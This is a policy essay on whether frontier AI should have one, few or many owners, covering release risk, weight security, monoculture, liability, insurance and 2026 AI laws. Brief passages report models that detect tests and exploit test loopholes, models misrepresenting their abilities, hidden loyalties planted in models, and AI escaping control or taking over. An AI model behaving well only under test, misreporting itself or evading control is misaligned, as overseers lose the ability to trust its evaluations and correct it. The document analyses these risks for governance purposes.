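A lead can also help the people who defend against AI misuse. In *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), a game-theoretic model of AI releases, society's welfare depends more on the capability gap between defenders and attackers than on how capable the newest model is. Giving defenders a new model first, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, keeps attackers a generation behind as long as they have no substitute.

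Time to test helps only if the developer uses it for testing. A developer that bears only 10% of the harm from a release would still bear only 10% if it had no rivals. With a secure lead, it no longer fears losing the market by being cautious, but it still has little reason to pay for tests that mainly protect other people. Rivals sometimes give it a reason. Hadshar and Davidson note that companies look for faults in each other's systems, publish safety research to appear more responsible, and build safer products if customers can tell the difference. Judging whether these incentives outweigh the pressure to hurry requires the economic models of racing.

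They also doubt that a merger would lengthen the American lead. Pooling the West's compute should speed up its research, but a merged project would probably be more bureaucratic and less inventive. China might also respond by merging its own projects, perhaps more efficiently. Even if the lead grew, a government that had merged its companies to beat China would find it politically hard to pause partway through to test its models.

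The argument from a secure lead is probably right if the lead is long, safe from theft, and held by a developer that wants to use it for testing, but no developer currently has such a lead.

### Fewer copies to guard

A thief who wants a frontier model's weights needs to break into only one of the companies that have them. If the thief has a 10% chance against each of three developers, the chance of succeeding at least once is 27%. Merging the three reduces the risk as long as the merged developer's chance of being robbed is below 27%. Hadshar and Davidson give some reasons to think it would be: a single project would have fewer security systems that could fail, more money to spend on them, and probably the US government's best protection.

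A merged project would also be a more tempting target. Foreign intelligence services might attack it earlier and harder than they would any one of three companies. Some weaknesses grow with an organisation's size, because more employees and buildings give an intruder more ways in. Hadshar and Davidson can't say whether merging would make theft by China less likely, but they think it more likely to stop thieves with fewer resources. They add that the government could provide or require strong security at several companies without merging them.

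Counting developers is a rough way to count model copies, because a developer that rents compute may run its model in several other companies' data centres.

Keeping the weights secret also lets a developer monitor and withdraw a model, which is why Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in July 2026 that open weights can carry a higher risk. This is mainly an argument for closed weights rather than for few owners, since thirty developers could all keep their weights secret and a monopolist could publish its own. The number of owners still matters because, by the logic of the curse, each additional developer makes it more likely that at least one will publish.

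Anthropic sells access to closed models and would gain from restrictions on open ones. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, says he opposes a ban on open models because criminals would ignore it. He wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Those tests would apply regardless of the number of developers.

An industry letter published by Microsoft (2026) takes the opposing view, arguing that intruders can breach closed models too, that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. A hidden flaw in a model that every hospital used would affect all of them at once, but if they used ten different models, most would probably be unaffected. Publishing the weights would also help outsiders find the flaw, as the first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) acknowledges. Microsoft has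 a commercial interest too, because it rents out computing capacity that customers can use to run open models.

The two sides are partly addressing different dangers. The letter argues that people who defend computer networks need models as good as the attackers'. This is reasonable for software, because companies can often fix a flaw within days of learning about it. Amodei's main counterexample is biology, where he fears that a capable model could help somebody turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while developing and distributing a defence would take years. If he is right, limiting the number of copies makes much more sense for biological capabilities than for the ability to find software flaws. He would settle the question by testing models before release, which seems better than assuming the answer.

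### Fewer parties to an agreement

An agreement to pause requires rivals to trust each other, and there are three pairs of rivals among three companies but 780 among forty. If each company independently has a 90% chance of honouring the agreement, the chance that all of them do is 73% with three companies, 59% with five, and about 1.5% with forty. If one company breaks the agreement, the others may then have a reason to follow. Some people in the industry want such agreements. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, as hoping that voluntary slowdowns become common until developers have shared safety standards.

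Small groups can still fail to agree. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council can each veto a resolution, and they often have. Bostrom and colleagues treat the veto as the unilateralist's curse in reverse. If all five owners in the worked example had to approve a release, at least one would block a good release 58% of the time.

Large groups sometimes manage to coordinate, too. In 1974 many American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. The pause held until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975, where they broadly agreed on guidelines for resuming the work. But these scientists shared professional norms and were not giving up billions of dollars in sales. A pause would cost AI developers more, so whether they could agree on one probably depends more on how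 many of them there are.

A small number of companies can more easily agree on safety, but also on prices, which is one reason competition law limits what they may discuss.

### From a few developers to one

With a single merged project, no domestic rival can release first or break an agreement. But in the worked example, a single owner still releases a harmful model 16% of the time, about five times as often as a majority of five independent judges would. A merged project therefore needs some way to bring independent judgments into its decisions, and the main proposals differ mostly in how they try to do that.

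The simplest proposal is to merge the Western projects under close US government involvement. Hadshar and Davidson lean against it, mainly because one organisation would hold so much power and could then ignore its own checks. They also think that regulation could control most of the racing between Western companies, while a merger would probably intensify the race with China. They would change their minds if good security turned out to be possible at one project but not at several, if regulation failed, or if China were unable to keep up. They put the risk of catastrophe from AI that escapes human control below 10%, which they say is lower than many people's estimates. Someone who thinks the risk is much higher could accept their reasoning and still prefer the merger. They think how well a project is run matters more than whether there is one project or several.

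MacAskill tentatively favours a project that several governments own together, modelled on Intelsat, the intergovernmental organisation that once ran much of the world's satellite communications. The United States, eight allies and any countries that joined later would fund the project, hire one or more companies to build the models, and ban large training runs outside it unless the project approved them. The United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to carry ordinary decisions, but releasing a model or publishing its weights would take two-thirds. The project would encrypt the weights and divide them among the founding members. Half of the data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that could shut the data centres down.

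This design deals with the curse better than a national project would, because no government could release a model alone. However, the switches might make it too easy to stop a good project. If any one of the nine founders could use them alone, and each had a 16% chance of wrongly wanting to stop a good project, at least one would want to stop it 79% of the time. The real figure should be much lower, because governments would presumably hesitate to shut down something they had paid for, but some risk remains. MacAskill suspects that the US government would refuse the switches, and mentions a weaker version in which each country could destroy only its own chips.

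His other, more basic reservations are that nobody has governed a technology like this before, that the project might decide slowly or badly, and that it could concentrate more power than well-regulated private companies would. He has become more hesitant about the proposal since first writing it. He now thinks it more likely that using AI systems to do AI research will speed up progress only modestly, and that ordinary commercial incentives will be enough to make AI systems do what people want. Both changes in his views weaken the case for giving anyone a monopoly.

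Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) adds a reason to involve several democracies. If progress is so fast that the first project to build AI at the level of human experts in practice governs the world, several governments could stop any one of them from taking over. The note also proposes making the arrangement temporary, so that people can design a permanent one later with better advice. It does not claim that an international project is the best choice overall.

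A narrower proposal would centralise only part of the work. Hadshar and Davidson suggest it as one way to limit a merged project's power, though they have not seen a plan for a single project that convinces them. The project would do only safety testing and *pre-training*, the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text and other data. It would then have to give competing companies access to models close to its best, which they would adapt for particular uses and sell. Only one organisation would decide when to train a more capable base model, but customers would still have a choice of suppliers and competitive prices.

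Part of the race could continue after pre-training, because developers now get much of their improvement from reinforcement learning at that later stage. The competing companies might still hurry to add dangerous abilities to a base model that had passed its tests. The central project could prevent some of this by keeping the weights on its own servers and checking each adapted model before a company sold it. But it would then be approving its customers' products as well as its own models, which would give it much of the power that the design is meant to deny it.

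## The case for many owners

Hadshar and Davidson lean against a merger mainly because, if the merged project were the only one with the best models, nobody of similar strength could stop it from using them against other people. People who want more owners also argue that rivals and outside researchers catch mistakes, that a fault in one widely used model hits all its users at once, and that companies have to compete on safety. The argument about power rests on reasoning about AI that nobody has built yet. Researchers have measured how often models share faults, though mostly on test questions and in simulations. There is hardly any data on whether customers reward a careful developer.

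### Power over everyone else

Even a dictator needs soldiers and officials to carry out orders, and they can refuse. In Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could make these people unnecessary. They consider future systems that are better than the top human experts at weapons development, strategic planning and hacking. They think someone could use such systems to stage a coup even in an established democracy, and that heads of AI projects, heads of state and military officials are the most likely to try.

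They describe three sources of danger. A leader could use AI systems that obey no one else to replace people who might refuse an order. Someone could secretly train a model to be loyal to them, and an army or a ministry might then install it. Or a small group could have sole access to the abilities that make a coup possible. Having several developers helps most against sole access, because a government under attack could get a comparable model from another company. It helps somewhat against hidden loyalties, because more people outside the company would know how to look for them. It does little to stop a president from replacing soldiers with AI systems, because the president can buy them from any company willing to sell.

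In Forethought's note on merging the Western projects, Hadshar and Davidson consider one project much more dangerous than several. Companies that compete have to sell good models quickly and cheaply or lose customers, so other people get nearly the same abilities as the companies themselves. A monopolist could keep its best model to itself. It would probably also be closer to the US government, because it wouldn't have to share the president's attention with other projects. Hadshar and Davidson think requiring the merged project to sell access would be a weaker safeguard than competition, because a company with competitors has to keep selling to survive.

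In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the economist Jean-Paul Carvalho (2025) starts from market power instead. He explores a disaster that he considers possible but unlikely. In this scenario, governments that badly want growth and fear foreign rivals exempt AI companies from ordinary rules. The companies use this advantage to absorb other industries, such as energy and logistics, until they can punish a country by cutting off the AI that its economy runs on. Carvalho sees competition policy as a critical way to prevent this, but he notes that the threat depends on how hard and expensive it is to catch up with the leaders. The best open-weight models are now about four months behind, so a country that lost access to the leading models would have a decent substitute. If the leader were several years ahead, the threat would be much more serious.

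Critics can reply that Hadshar and Davidson worry too much about people seizing power with AI and too little about people losing control of it. Suppose that a merger would reduce the chance of losing control by a fifth, and that a permanent dictatorship would be as bad as losing control. If the chance of losing control is 10%, the merger removes 2 percentage points of risk, so it does more harm than good if it raises the chance of dictatorship by more than that. If the chance of losing control is 50%, the threshold rises to 10 points. Hadshar and Davidson put the chance of losing control below 10%, and they acknowledge that they haven't modelled this trade-off. They would also reject the assumed one-fifth reduction, because they expect a merger to make China race harder.

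Somebody who wanted to seize power with AI would have to give it weapons and remove the people who could intervene, which would also make it easier for an AI system with its own aims to take over. This is another reason to prevent a monopoly. But because of the unilateralist's curse, each additional developer is another chance for somebody to build a system that nobody can control. The argument about power therefore supports having a second or third developer much more strongly than having a tenth.

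### Finding mistakes

Outsiders find faults that a developer missed or would rather not discuss, as when Amazon's researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. But most outsiders can test a closed model only by sending it requests. Someone with the weights can study how the model works internally, remove its safeguards to see what it can do, and repeat an experiment on the same version years later. This matters most for deliberately hidden faults, since a model with a secret loyalty might answer millions of ordinary questions normally. The owner of a closed model can give researchers deeper access, but it chooses them and can end the arrangement if it dislikes their findings.

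Supporters of open weights accept that criminals can use published models, but ask how much this adds to what criminals could already do. Sayash Kapoor and co-authors developed this argument from *marginal risk* in 2024. To assess a danger such as AI-written phishing emails, they first examine how serious it is without open models and how well existing defences work. They then look for evidence that open models make it worse, and assess how hard it would be to defend against the additional attacks. They concluded that research on several dangers, including cyberattacks and bioweapons, was too incomplete to establish the marginal risk.

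Models are far more capable now, and how much a release helps an attacker depends on who the attacker is. As in Commey's model, the same release can add little to a foreign intelligence service's abilities but a great deal to a teenager's.

Comparing each model with those already available can also understate the total risk from successive releases. Suppose ten developers in turn each publish a model that raises the yearly chance of a disastrous attack by one percentage point. Each can truthfully say that its own release added little, but together they have added ten points.

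The best reply to the case for open weights is that nobody can undo publication, so it can be worth waiting even when a release looks beneficial. Suppose publishing a model is worth 10 if it has no serious flaw and −100 if it has one, and the chance of a flaw is 5%. On average, publishing now is worth

0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5

Suppose the developer instead offers the model on its own servers for six months. This gives it an 80% chance of discovering a flaw if there is one, but the delay costs a fifth of the benefit. If it publishes only when it has found nothing, the average value is

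0.95 × 8 − 0.01 × 100 = 6.6

Waiting is better here. If the chance of a flaw were only 1%, publishing at once would be better, 8.9 to 7.7. These numbers are invented, but they show that the case for waiting depends on how likely a serious flaw is and whether six months of limited use would reveal it.

Skilled outsiders could also study the weights on secure machines without anyone publishing them. This would provide much of the scrutiny that supporters of open weights want, with much less risk. The owner would have to agree to it, or a law would have to require it.

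### When everyone uses the same model

A farmer who plants a single variety of wheat can lose the whole harvest to one disease. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) uses the term *algorithmic monoculture* for a similar situation, where many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm.

Suppose 1,000 qualified people each apply to three employers, and each employer's software wrongly rejects 10% of them. There are 300 wrong rejections whichever software the employers use. But if they use three programs whose mistakes are independent, about one applicant is rejected everywhere, compared with 100 if they all use the same program. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) measure this effect by dividing the share of people who fail everywhere by the share that independent mistakes would produce. For the shared program in the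 example, that is 10% divided by 0.1%, or 100. When they trained models on datasets used in fairness research, sharing training data reliably raised the ratio. Building on the same general-purpose model raised it only sometimes, depending on how they adapted the model.

Monoculture can also make decisions worse on average, even if the shared algorithm is more accurate than what it replaces. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove this for two firms that each hire one person. Suppose there are three candidates, one excellent and two useless. A firm's own recruiter ranks the excellent candidate first 50% of the time, second 30% and last 20%. An algorithm available to both firms is more accurate, ranking that candidate first 60% of the time, second 20% and last 20%. The firms choose in random order, and each takes the highest remaining candidate on its list. The table gives a firm's chance of hiring the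 excellent candidate.

| | Rival uses its own recruiter | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own recruiter | 41.3% | 38.0% |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 47.5% | 40.0% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm than with its own recruiter, whatever its rival does. But if both use the algorithm, each has a 40% chance of hiring the excellent candidate, compared with 41.3% if both keep their recruiters. When the algorithm ranks her last, both firms miss her, whereas a second recruiter would have assessed her independently.

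The loss in this example is only about 3%. Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) prove in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* that, for any number of firms and sources of advice, the best possible outcome is at most twice as good as the one that self-interested firms reach. This holds if each source is more likely to rank any two candidates correctly than incorrectly. Without that condition, the loss has no limit. They find the result reassuring, but it is less reassuring for AI safety, because every source may be wrong when they share a blind spot.

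More owners would help only if their models made different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. On another set, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, by about 2 percentage points on the first set and 7 on the second. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies.

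Using different models still helped a good deal in their simulation of hiring, in which twenty firms filling the same job each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. When all twenty used the same model, three-quarters of the applicants got no interview anywhere. With twenty different models, about 20% got none, although independent choices would have left out only 0.3%. Some of those people were presumably unsuited to the job. But the employers made the best hires when they used each AI company's latest model, because accuracy mattered more to them than diversity.

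Later studies found similar patterns, but not all of them are good evidence. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* measured how much ten copies of one model add to each other as forecasters. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) puts their combined value at about 1.4 independent forecasters. This follows from a standard formula, in which N forecasters whose errors have an average correlation ρ are worth

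N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

With ten copies and a correlation of 0.68, the result is 1.4.

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, asked seven models how they would trade in each of 64 scenarios. They examined the part of each model's trading not explained by the gap between an asset's price and its true value. Averaging this part over more models reduced its variation only to about half that of a single model, so even an unlimited number of models would reduce it no more than about two independent traders would. More capable models behaved more alike, and whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference to how alike they were. But seven models make only 21 overlapping pairs, few of them from the same company, so the experiment could easily have missed such a difference.

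In a separate experiment, Ross and colleagues simulated a whole market. More AI traders brought the price closer to the true value when their information was right. When they all read commentary that undervalued the asset by 25% to 30%, pricing errors rose to five to seven times the baseline. Each simulation used only one model, so the experiment doesn't show whether a mixture of models would have been safer.

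*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. This is weak evidence that the models forecast alike, because Spiro calculates each error by subtracting the outcome, 0 or 1, from the forecast, so all the models' errors on a question include the same outcome. If half the outcomes were 1, two people who independently picked random forecasts between 0 and 1 would have an error correlation of 0.75.

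Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, argue more generally that models, like students taking an exam, may miss the same questions because the questions are hard. When they allowed for difficulty in the data that Kim and colleagues had used, most of the excess agreement shrank, and some of it became slightly negative. But they had to infer difficulty from which questions the models got wrong, so if every model has the same blind spot, the questions that expose it look hard. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, which probably share a lot, even those seemed unrelated. They can't tell whether models make the same mistakes because the questions are hard or because the models share blind spots.

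If a hospital relies on two models and both fail on the same day, the cause hardly matters to the hospital. The cause matters more when deciding how many owners there should be, because new developers can bring different training methods but can't make hard questions easier.

Having several suppliers is most useful when a problem affects only one of them. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which looks at AI from an insurer's point of view, gives the example of a developer suddenly withdrawing a widely used model. When Anthropic switched off Fable 5 in June, a business that also had a contract with OpenAI could keep working. Having several suppliers helps less against the other dangers the paper lists, such as tricks that bypass every developer's safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also warns that separately built models may share weaknesses.

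### Whether being careful pays

A hospital choosing between two equally capable models should prefer the one less likely to leak patient records. If enough customers choose this way, competition makes models safer. Forethought's note calls this a "race to the top" and counts it as a reason to keep several developers, but gives no data on how strong the effect is.

Anthropic's growth is the most obvious possible example. The company presents itself as focused on safety, and by Menlo Ventures' figures its share of business spending on language models more than tripled between 2023 and 2025. But it also had very good models, and we can't tell from the spending figures how much customers cared about safety. A convincing test would be to offer customers models of similar ability and price but different safety records, and see which they bought.

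Even then, customers would mostly pay for their own safety. A bank wants a model that doesn't leak its data or invent figures. It gains much less from a filter that stops somebody else from designing a virus, and it is worse off if the filter also blocks harmless work, as Fable 5's stricter filter did for some programmers after June. Competition for customers should therefore do more to make models reliable and private than to protect other people from misuse.

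Customers also have to be able to tell which model is safer. *Beyond Monoliths* (Quirke, Oozeer and colleagues, 2025) cites tests in which models misrepresented their own abilities and their advantages over competitors. Using another AI model to compare models can mislead too. Kim and colleagues found that models used as judges overrated less accurate models, especially ones from the same company, because they accepted mistakes they would have made themselves. A safety test that relied on such a judge might miss dangers that both models share.

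Employees may care more than customers about harm to strangers, and an engineer who thinks her employer is reckless can move to a competitor. If there were only one project, she could only leave the field or go abroad. This is a sensible reason to want at least two developers, but Hadshar and Davidson don't provide evidence that staff move for this reason or that losing them changes a company's release decisions.

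### Many owners of what

People who favor many owners disagree about what should be widely owned. Developers of open-weight models want many people to hold the models themselves. Competition advocates, such as the AI Now Institute and the Open Markets Institute, are more concerned with the few companies that supply everyone else. In MIT Technology Review's *Make no mistake—AI is owned by Big Tech* (2023), Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West of AI Now and Meredith Whittaker, the president of Signal, argue that open models alone can't fix this dependence on a few suppliers. Many open projects rely on large technology companies for computing credits or share revenue with them. The three want governments to separate the business of providing computing infrastructure from that of building models and applications.

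Such a separation would stop Google from favouring its own models when it rents out chips. But it might not increase the number of companies that can afford to build a frontier model, so the same three developers could keep making most of the first decisions about new capabilities.

Quirke and colleagues, most of whom work at the AI company Martian, want thousands of specialised models instead of a few general ones. Programs called judges would assess what each model does well, and programs called routers would send each request to the most suitable model. The researchers support this proposal with Condorcet's jury theorem, which says that the majority vote of a large group will almost always be correct if the voters are independent and each is right more than half the time. But AI models aren't independent, and many specialised models are adaptations of the same few base models. In one of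 Kim and colleagues' datasets, two models with the same architecture chose the same wrong answer about 8 percentage points more often than two with different architectures. If everyone used the same router, it would also be a new single point of failure.

The disagreement about competition itself is sharper. Quirke and colleagues blame intense competition for the pressure to test too little and release too soon, and the AI Now article also says the large companies release systems before they are ready. Hadshar and Davidson think competition can push developers either toward or away from hurried releases, and they expect regulation to control much of the harm. If competition mainly causes hurried releases, adding developers will lead to worse decisions about when to release, even though it disperses power.

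Hadshar and Davidson also want strong protection against theft of the weights, which is hard to reconcile with publishing the best models. One of their suggestions for keeping a developer from getting too far ahead is to make it sell competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective compute (compute adjusted for better training methods) as its best model. This would give the leader more rivals while keeping the weights away from the general public. But thieves could steal the weights from any company that bought them, and the buyers would all start from the same model and inherit any faults its developer had missed.

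## The case for binding rules, whatever the number of owners

If a law forbids dangerous releases and is enforced, the number of developers matters much less. Supporters of this view want every owner to pass an inspection, pay for the damage it causes, or insure against that damage. Hadshar and Davidson use part of this argument to explain why they prefer regulation to a merger. By December 2026 the European Union and three American states had adopted laws on frontier models, but none of the state laws lets an official block a release because the model is dangerous. The laws are too new to have much of a record, so the case rests mostly on economic theory and on what the statutes allow.

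### Adding a regulator

Under a legal minimum, legislators decide which models to cover, usually by the amount of compute used in training. The developer tests its model for certain dangers, an inspector checks the results, and an authority refuses permission if the model fails.

In the worked example of the unilateralist's curse, each owner had a 16% chance of mistaking a harmful model for a good one. Suppose a regulator must also approve the release, and that it is as likely as each owner to make this mistake but errs independently of them. The table shows the chance that the harmful model is released.

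| Owners | No regulator | Regulator decides once for all owners | Regulator judges each application afresh |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 16% | 3% | 3% |
| Three | 40% | 6% | 7% |
| Five | 58% | 9% | 12% |
| Forty | Almost 100% | 16% | 64% |

Forty owners under a regulator that makes one decision for all of them do no worse than a single owner without a regulator, which is a strong argument for rules over mergers. The argument weakens if each developer can apply separately and hope for a more lenient reading, because forty applications give the regulator forty chances to wrongly approve a harmful model. The regulator also wrongly refuses 16% of good models, so its veto is worth having only when harmful releases are common or very damaging.

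The regulator's mistakes are independent of the developer's only if the regulator has its own evidence. If it relies on the developer's test results, it will miss whatever the tests missed. The second *International AI Safety Report* finds that pre-release tests have become less reliable because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. A legal minimum based on such tests could pass a model that behaves well only when tested. Nobody can check afterwards whether the pass mark was right for a kind of disaster that has never happened.

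Compute thresholds also go out of date. If training methods keep halving the compute needed for a given level of performance every eight months, then after two years a developer could match a model that just met the threshold using only an eighth of the compute. The new model would fall well below the threshold.

### Making the developer pay

Liability leaves the release decision with the company but makes it pay if someone who was harmed sues and proves that the model caused the harm. A company that expects this will spend more on safety beforehand. In Commey's notation, liability raises χ, the share of the harm that the company bears. Liability fully aligns the company's choice with society's only if the company expects to bear all the harm it causes to others.

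This mechanism fails for very large harms, because a company can't lose more than it has. Suppose a release has a 1-in-1,000 chance of doing $1 trillion of damage, and another $100 million of testing would halve that chance. The testing is worth $500 million to society on average, but only $50 million to a company with $100 billion in assets, so the company skips it. Lawyers call such a company *judgment-proof*. It would pay for the testing only if it could lose at least $200 billion, so liability would work better here if two companies of this size merged. A small laboratory that publishes its weights and owns almost nothing has much less to lose in court.

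*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists other reasons why companies take too little care. A company may expect a government bailout, which again caps its losses. It may think it must win a race for market share to survive, so a lawsuit years later hardly matters. Founders of young companies also tend to be overconfident. Trout finds these problems less serious when a product injures its buyer, because customers can punish the seller. They are worst for catastrophes that hit other people.

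Proving who is responsible is another obstacle. If a criminal uses an open-weight model that a stranger has modified, the developer can blame the criminal, the stranger, or the owner of the computer it ran on. Trout favours rules under which the developer pays whether or not it was careless, or is the only party that victims can sue. New York has not done this. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* expressly lets a large developer argue that somebody else was responsible. It gives victims no new right to sue, but leaves their existing rights unchanged.

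### Making the developer insure

Mandatory insurance is meant to ensure that there is enough money to pay for damage. Before releasing a model, the developer must find an insurer willing to cover a certain amount of damage. The insurer inspects the company, sets a price according to the risk, requires precautions, and can refuse coverage. A refusal would stop the release, so the insurer has something close to a regulator's veto, and it loses its own money if it approves too easily.

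However, insurance also weakens the incentive to be careful, a problem called *moral hazard*. If a policy covers $10 billion of damage and the premium doesn't depend on the developer's behaviour, an accident of that size costs the developer nothing extra. Trout therefore asks when an insurer's inspections, conditions and differences in premiums prevent more harm than the cover encourages. Researchers have found that some insurers paid for safety research and enforced safety codes, while others underpriced risks to win customers or coached them to meet requirements only on paper.

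Insurance would not give a company enough financial reason to prevent the largest harms either, unless the cover were enormous. If the company in the example had to buy $20 billion of perfectly priced cover, the extra testing would save it $60 million in premiums and expected losses, which is still less than the $100 million the testing costs. The company would need $100 billion of cover before testing paid for itself. Pricing would also be mostly guesswork, because with twenty such releases a year across the industry, an insurer would wait fifty years on average for its first claim.

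Trout proposes requiring the few major developers to insure against catastrophes, but not routine accidents, through a single specialised insurer. Ideally this would be a *mutual*, an insurer owned by its customers. A developer's own subsidiary would not qualify. No competitor could undercut a single insurer with laxer terms, and members of a mutual have a reason to watch each other because they share the losses. The proposal suits a concentrated industry much better than one with forty developers. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, though that company did not fund the research.

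### What the laws require before a release

The laws mostly require developers to write down how they manage risks, do what they have written, and report what goes wrong. None of them requires developers to buy insurance.

| Law | Who is covered | Before release | Who can stop a release on safety grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, enforceable against general-purpose models since August 2026 | Developers of general-purpose models, with the strictest duties for those posing systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ training operations | For the strictest group, evaluate the model, try to make it fail, reduce the risks and secure it | The European Commission can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled |
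| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with fuller duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Publish a report on the model; large developers also need a safety framework | Nobody |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405, signed September 2026 | AI auditors | Nothing | Nobody |
| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53, plus registration; framework and yearly audit from 2028 | Nobody |
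| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53, plus registration | Nobody |

The European power is the strongest, but the Commission does not license each model before release. It can demand documents, examine a model, ask for its withdrawal and fine a developer that refuses. The fine can reach 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers work for a model on the developer's own servers, but a recall would come too late for an open-weight model. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* mentions a common complaint that the Act delays Europeans' access to the newest models, which is a real loss if the models are safe.

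Under the New York act, a large developer must publish its *frontier AI framework*, which describes how it assesses catastrophic risks and weighs them when deciding whether to release a model. A catastrophic risk is the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident involving, for example, a biological weapon or a model that escapes control. With each new model, the developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and the role outsiders played in them. It can publish this summary on the day of release, which leaves no time for anyone to object before the model is out.

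The act also makes it an offence for a large developer to break its own framework, which turns a voluntary promise into a legal duty. This is the part of the law most likely to affect a release. A company that has promised not to release a certain kind of model can no longer quietly release one, though it can still change the promise. It has 30 days to publish a material change and the reasons for it, so on its face the act would let a company loosen its framework, release the model and explain the change afterwards.

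The fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, and for each later one at most $3 million. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $3 million on compute about every 40 minutes. The European limit for a developer with $20 billion in revenue would be $600 million. Bad publicity may deter American developers more than the fines do.

New York nearly adopted a stricter rule. MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* describes the 2025 bill, which would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but would have left that judgment to the developers themselves. The final version drops the ban. Large developers need a current registration to operate in New York, but it covers their owners, addresses and contacts, not the safety of their models. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that a new state research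 centre will independently evaluate advanced systems and help review the frameworks, which could at least give the state its own evidence.

Illinois goes further on inspection. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the findings. The auditor sees unredacted documents and assesses the company's internal controls, and the developer then publishes the report with permitted redactions. But because the audit checks whether the company followed the law and its own framework, a company with a poor framework could pass. An annual audit may also arrive months after a release. In *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), Latham & Watkins expects few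 auditors to have both the independence and the technical knowledge the law requires.

California has started by regulating AI auditors. Its September laws set up a register and independence standards for them but don't require any developer to hire one, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. An audit can, however, reduce a developer's legal liability. That is a sensible reward for a thorough audit, but a superficial one would protect the developer from lawsuits without making anyone safer. Days after signing the laws, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered officials to speed up parts of them and to consider placing verifiers inside frontier companies and creating a government-verified "kill switch". New York's governor is also studying emergency switches, according to Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes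 en 72 horas* (2026).

The state laws are better at catching mistakes after a release than at preventing them. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours in New York and Illinois and within 15 days in California. New York and Illinois also require large developers to send officials regular summaries of the risks from models they use only internally. This gives officials some information about the deployment decisions that outsiders are least likely to notice.

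### What Congress might change

A federal law could still override all the state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. In a December 2025 executive order, President Trump then told the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, and Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that none of the administration's main attempts to override the states has been a statute.

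The most relevant bill is the FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July 2026. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that it would require frontier developers to plan for severe risks, report incidents and submit to review by independent organisations. In its first form, it would also have replaced the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois. Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, announced on 19 November that federal law would instead set a minimum standard and states could keep stricter rules, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that the new version would also add disclosure and audits for AI systems that help build other AI systems.

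Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law by 2 December, when *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) appeared, and the federal government had not adopted general licensing. In May the administration was considering government clearance before some releases, which one of Trump's economic advisers compared to drug approval, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*. In June Trump instead signed an order setting up a voluntary review. The Commerce Department's order against Fable 5 that month shows that the federal government can sometimes interrupt a release anyway, but companies can't prepare for a test that has no written criteria.

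### Inspecting a few companies and their suppliers

Probably the best argument for combining concentration with rules is that a few rich companies are easier to supervise closely and can pay for that supervision. A regulator with thirty inspectors can assign ten to each of three developers, but less than one to each of forty. New York and Illinois charge large developers the cost of running their AI laws. Regulators can also carry out checks at the companies that rent out chips.

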